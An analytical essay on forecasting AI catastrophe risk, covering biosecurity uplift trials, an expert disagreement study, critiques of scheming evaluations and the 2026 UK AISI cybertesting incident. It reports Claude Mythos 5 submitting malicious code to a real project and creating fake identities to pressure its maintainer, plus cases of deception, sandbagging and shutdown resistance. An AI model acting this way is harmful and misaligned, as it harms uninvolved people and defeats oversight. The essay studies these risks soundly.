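For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability. One of these levels was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot laboratory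 experiments.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025.

The two medians show how surprising this was. A forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by the probability of each. Someone whose estimate is 0.3%, but would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the test, can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Anyone who held both views and then learned about o3 should, on the face of it, have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

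However, the 1.5% figure applies to a somewhat different situation from the one in which o3 passed the test. People who thought a pass was unlikely before 2030 would have taken an early one as a sign that AI in general was far ahead of their expectations. Although o3 was ahead on this test, its other abilities may have been close to what they expected.

The 1.5% looks high next to another of the study's estimates. When asked to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The experts thus treated a good test score as at least as alarming as a very large gain in practical ability, which makes sense only if the score reliably indicates such a gain.

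### Whether the score predicted practical help

Early studies of practical help from AI assessed written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND Corporation study that randomly assigned groups drawn from 45 participants to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.

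The largest public trial in a laboratory ran from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone through tasks relevant to virology. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

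Four of 77 people succeeded in one group and five of 76 in the other, so the trial could detect only a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI almost certainly did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed, but it could have doubled their chances. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this interval also includes no effect. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps.

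The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

In the same year, AI matched expert virologists on a test but gave novices no clear advantage in finishing the work. This is strong evidence against inferring practical help from the test score. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. It also doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who might make better use of correct advice and notice bad advice sooner.

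The Forecasting Research Institute used the trial to check its forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, five times the actual figure. The superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and the virologists did worst, at 40%.

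The same people also estimated the risk that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

They also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.3%. It would be 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

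risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

By this formula, a risk of about 0.2% would remain even if no novice ever succeeded, presumably from accidents and people who already have the skills. This part of the risk doesn't grow when novices succeed more often, so a fivefold gain in their success only about doubles the total. Multiplying the whole risk by five would assume that every outbreak depends on AI helping a novice.

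### Forecasters who disagree about extinction

Forecasters have no past human extinctions to compare with, as they do for epidemics, and their estimates of extinction risk differ far more. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100 and 11 who were not. The term covered extinction and any collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the unworried group were superforecasters.

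In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had two groups, one worried about an AI catastrophe and one not, spend eight weeks reading, debating in writing and talking on video calls. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well when asked.

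The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives median answers for six of these events. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, worried / unworried | Worried group's risk estimate, if it happens / if not | Unworried group's risk estimate, if it happens / if not |
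|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
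| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

AI has now solved mathematical problems far harder than most people expected in 2023. By the participants' own account, this should hardly change either group's estimate of catastrophic risk. Faster US economic growth would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group at all. Both groups responded most to a change of mind among people who already agreed with them.

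The METR finding did the most to bring the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. This is partly because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, and the unworried group gave this finding only a 1% chance. If it did happen, their estimate would rise tenfold but remain far below the worried group's.

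Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. For the unworried, the METR finding has a ratio of roughly 10, so two independent findings of that strength and a third with a ratio of 2 would be enough. But dangerous findings are unlikely to be independent, and nobody asked the participants how they would react to several at once.

The groups agreed about capability much more than about risk. The unworried group gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the unworried group by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More evidence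 of growing AI capability can't settle those questions.

The exact numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* deserve little trust. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent at most ten minutes on many of the answers. They answered the METR question twice, with slightly different wording. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's estimate was 20% if the finding occurred and 12% if it didn't. In the one-hour version, the estimates were 25% and 23%. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, but the paper leaves open how far to trust the 2100 forecasts of people who were right about 2030.

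### Lessons from research on apes

The unworried participants generally distrusted theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. Researchers have published many such demonstrations, in which models deceive people, cheat or resist being shut down. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of this work was too weak to show whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and take the danger seriously.

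They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers did not calculate how often she would make such a combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs, and ape language research collapsed.

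Stories about AI can mislead by leaving out human help. People often repeat that GPT-4 posed as a blind person while trying to hire a TaskRabbit worker to get it past a test meant to keep out bots. They seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Other studies lacked a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), researchers told a model to give wrong answers on dangerous subjects, and it did. A model that merely follows instructions would do the same, so the result was almost certain whether or not models underperform strategically. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

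Summerfield and colleagues also object to giving a model two conflicting instructions and then treating its choice as rebellion. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. They think words such as "pretending" are also too strong, because a model can play many roles and has no single identity to hide.

Their criticism is strongest where a risk estimate needs a frequency. A single verified case of deception shows that a model can deceive, and at least one of the studies they criticise claimed no more than that. Estimating risk also requires the model's propensity, meaning how often it deceives when nobody has steered it towards doing so, and one case provides very little evidence about that.

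An estimate of how likely models are to act harmfully has to include studies that found no harmful behavior, which a list of alarming incidents would leave out. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

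### Replaying the July incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test. The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

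Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports ten such runs out of 122 across all the models. If both counts cover the same tests, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models. The conditions were unusual, since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The Record reported that AISI said its own design choices had partly enabled the incident.

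Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a repeatable simulation to find out why the model had attacked (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

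The earlier studies lacked a control like this edit. The innocent explanation is that the model mistook the target for part of the exercise. If that fully explained the attacks, the edit should have reduced them, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

In Anthropic's separate replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The situation alone therefore does not explain the behaviour, although Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

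In the replays the target really was simulated, so when the model's written reasoning concluded that it was, the conclusion was true even if the reasons given were bad. The model may have picked up clues that it did not mention. Such clues can't excuse the original attack, whose target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning says that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise bad behaviour in any simulated test could be dismissed if the model stated that it was being tested.

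AISI called the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the model's mistakes about the target always favoured continuing. Summerfield and colleagues might object that the name suggests a motive, but the errors can be counted, and their one-sidedness doesn't depend on the name.

The 83% attack rate applies to runs that start from a point where the model was already close to attacking, so it is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. If a model reached such a point in one run out of 50 and attacked 83% of the time from there, it would attack in about 1.7% of all runs. With safeguards on and a less tempting task, the rate would presumably be lower still.

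The rate also changes from model to model. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for the older Mythos 5. In UK AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. The most capable models sometimes behave better than their predecessors and sometimes worse, so a forecaster can't extrapolate misconduct from a trend in capability.

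The incident and the replays mostly raise the estimated probability of the second step, that a system with a dangerous ability will use it without being asked. They are much weaker evidence about the third step, because AISI had deliberately removed one safeguard and the remaining one, a maintainer's review, worked.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor set a high standard for evidence in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to act on. But they argue that governments can't respond to every imaginable danger, and that nobody expects them to prepare for an alien invasion, for example. They also argue that putting a number on the risk from AI makes speculation look like measurement.

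Estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. Before Active Site's results came out, the middle half of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, for an outbreak only a few years away. The final estimates of the two groups in the extinction study differed by a factor of about 170. The 2022 tournament showed that good records on near-term questions don't indicate whose estimates to believe.

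In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to the essay by defending probabilities because they let people track who has been right. This argument supports forecasts about 2028, since the forecasters will learn from the result, but it does little to support forecasts of extinction by 2100. Other critics say that if the numbers are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

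Readers commenting on the institute's summary of the extinction study argued over who bears the burden of proof. One suggested that it falls on the worried side, which has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The worried participants' answer to the first point was that survival also requires many things to go right.

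People unworried about catastrophic risk from AI started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried people started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Which group seems to bear the burden of proof depends on which comparison is used. The observation about slow change is usually a good guide, but it is weaker here because both groups already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, which has no precedent.

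Some decisions don't require anyone to settle this. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.02%, and both groups' estimates are well above that. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 2%, and the groups disagree about whether it is. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much better objection to stopping AI development than to cheap safeguards that work. One of the unworried participants in the extinction study wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

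The longer good evidence takes, the more a government risks by waiting for it. AISI published its replays 87 days after it discovered the incident. Active Site's trial took 237 days from its first session to publication, long enough for METR's time horizon to double almost twice at 131 days per doubling. Such delays are tolerable for harms that people can notice and recover from. But nobody can wait to observe extinction, so any evidence about it has to come from the steps that would lead to it.

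Safeguards also take time to put in place. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% assuming AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. A government that waited for a trial to show a large effect would have to draft, pass and enforce such a law after the capability already existed.
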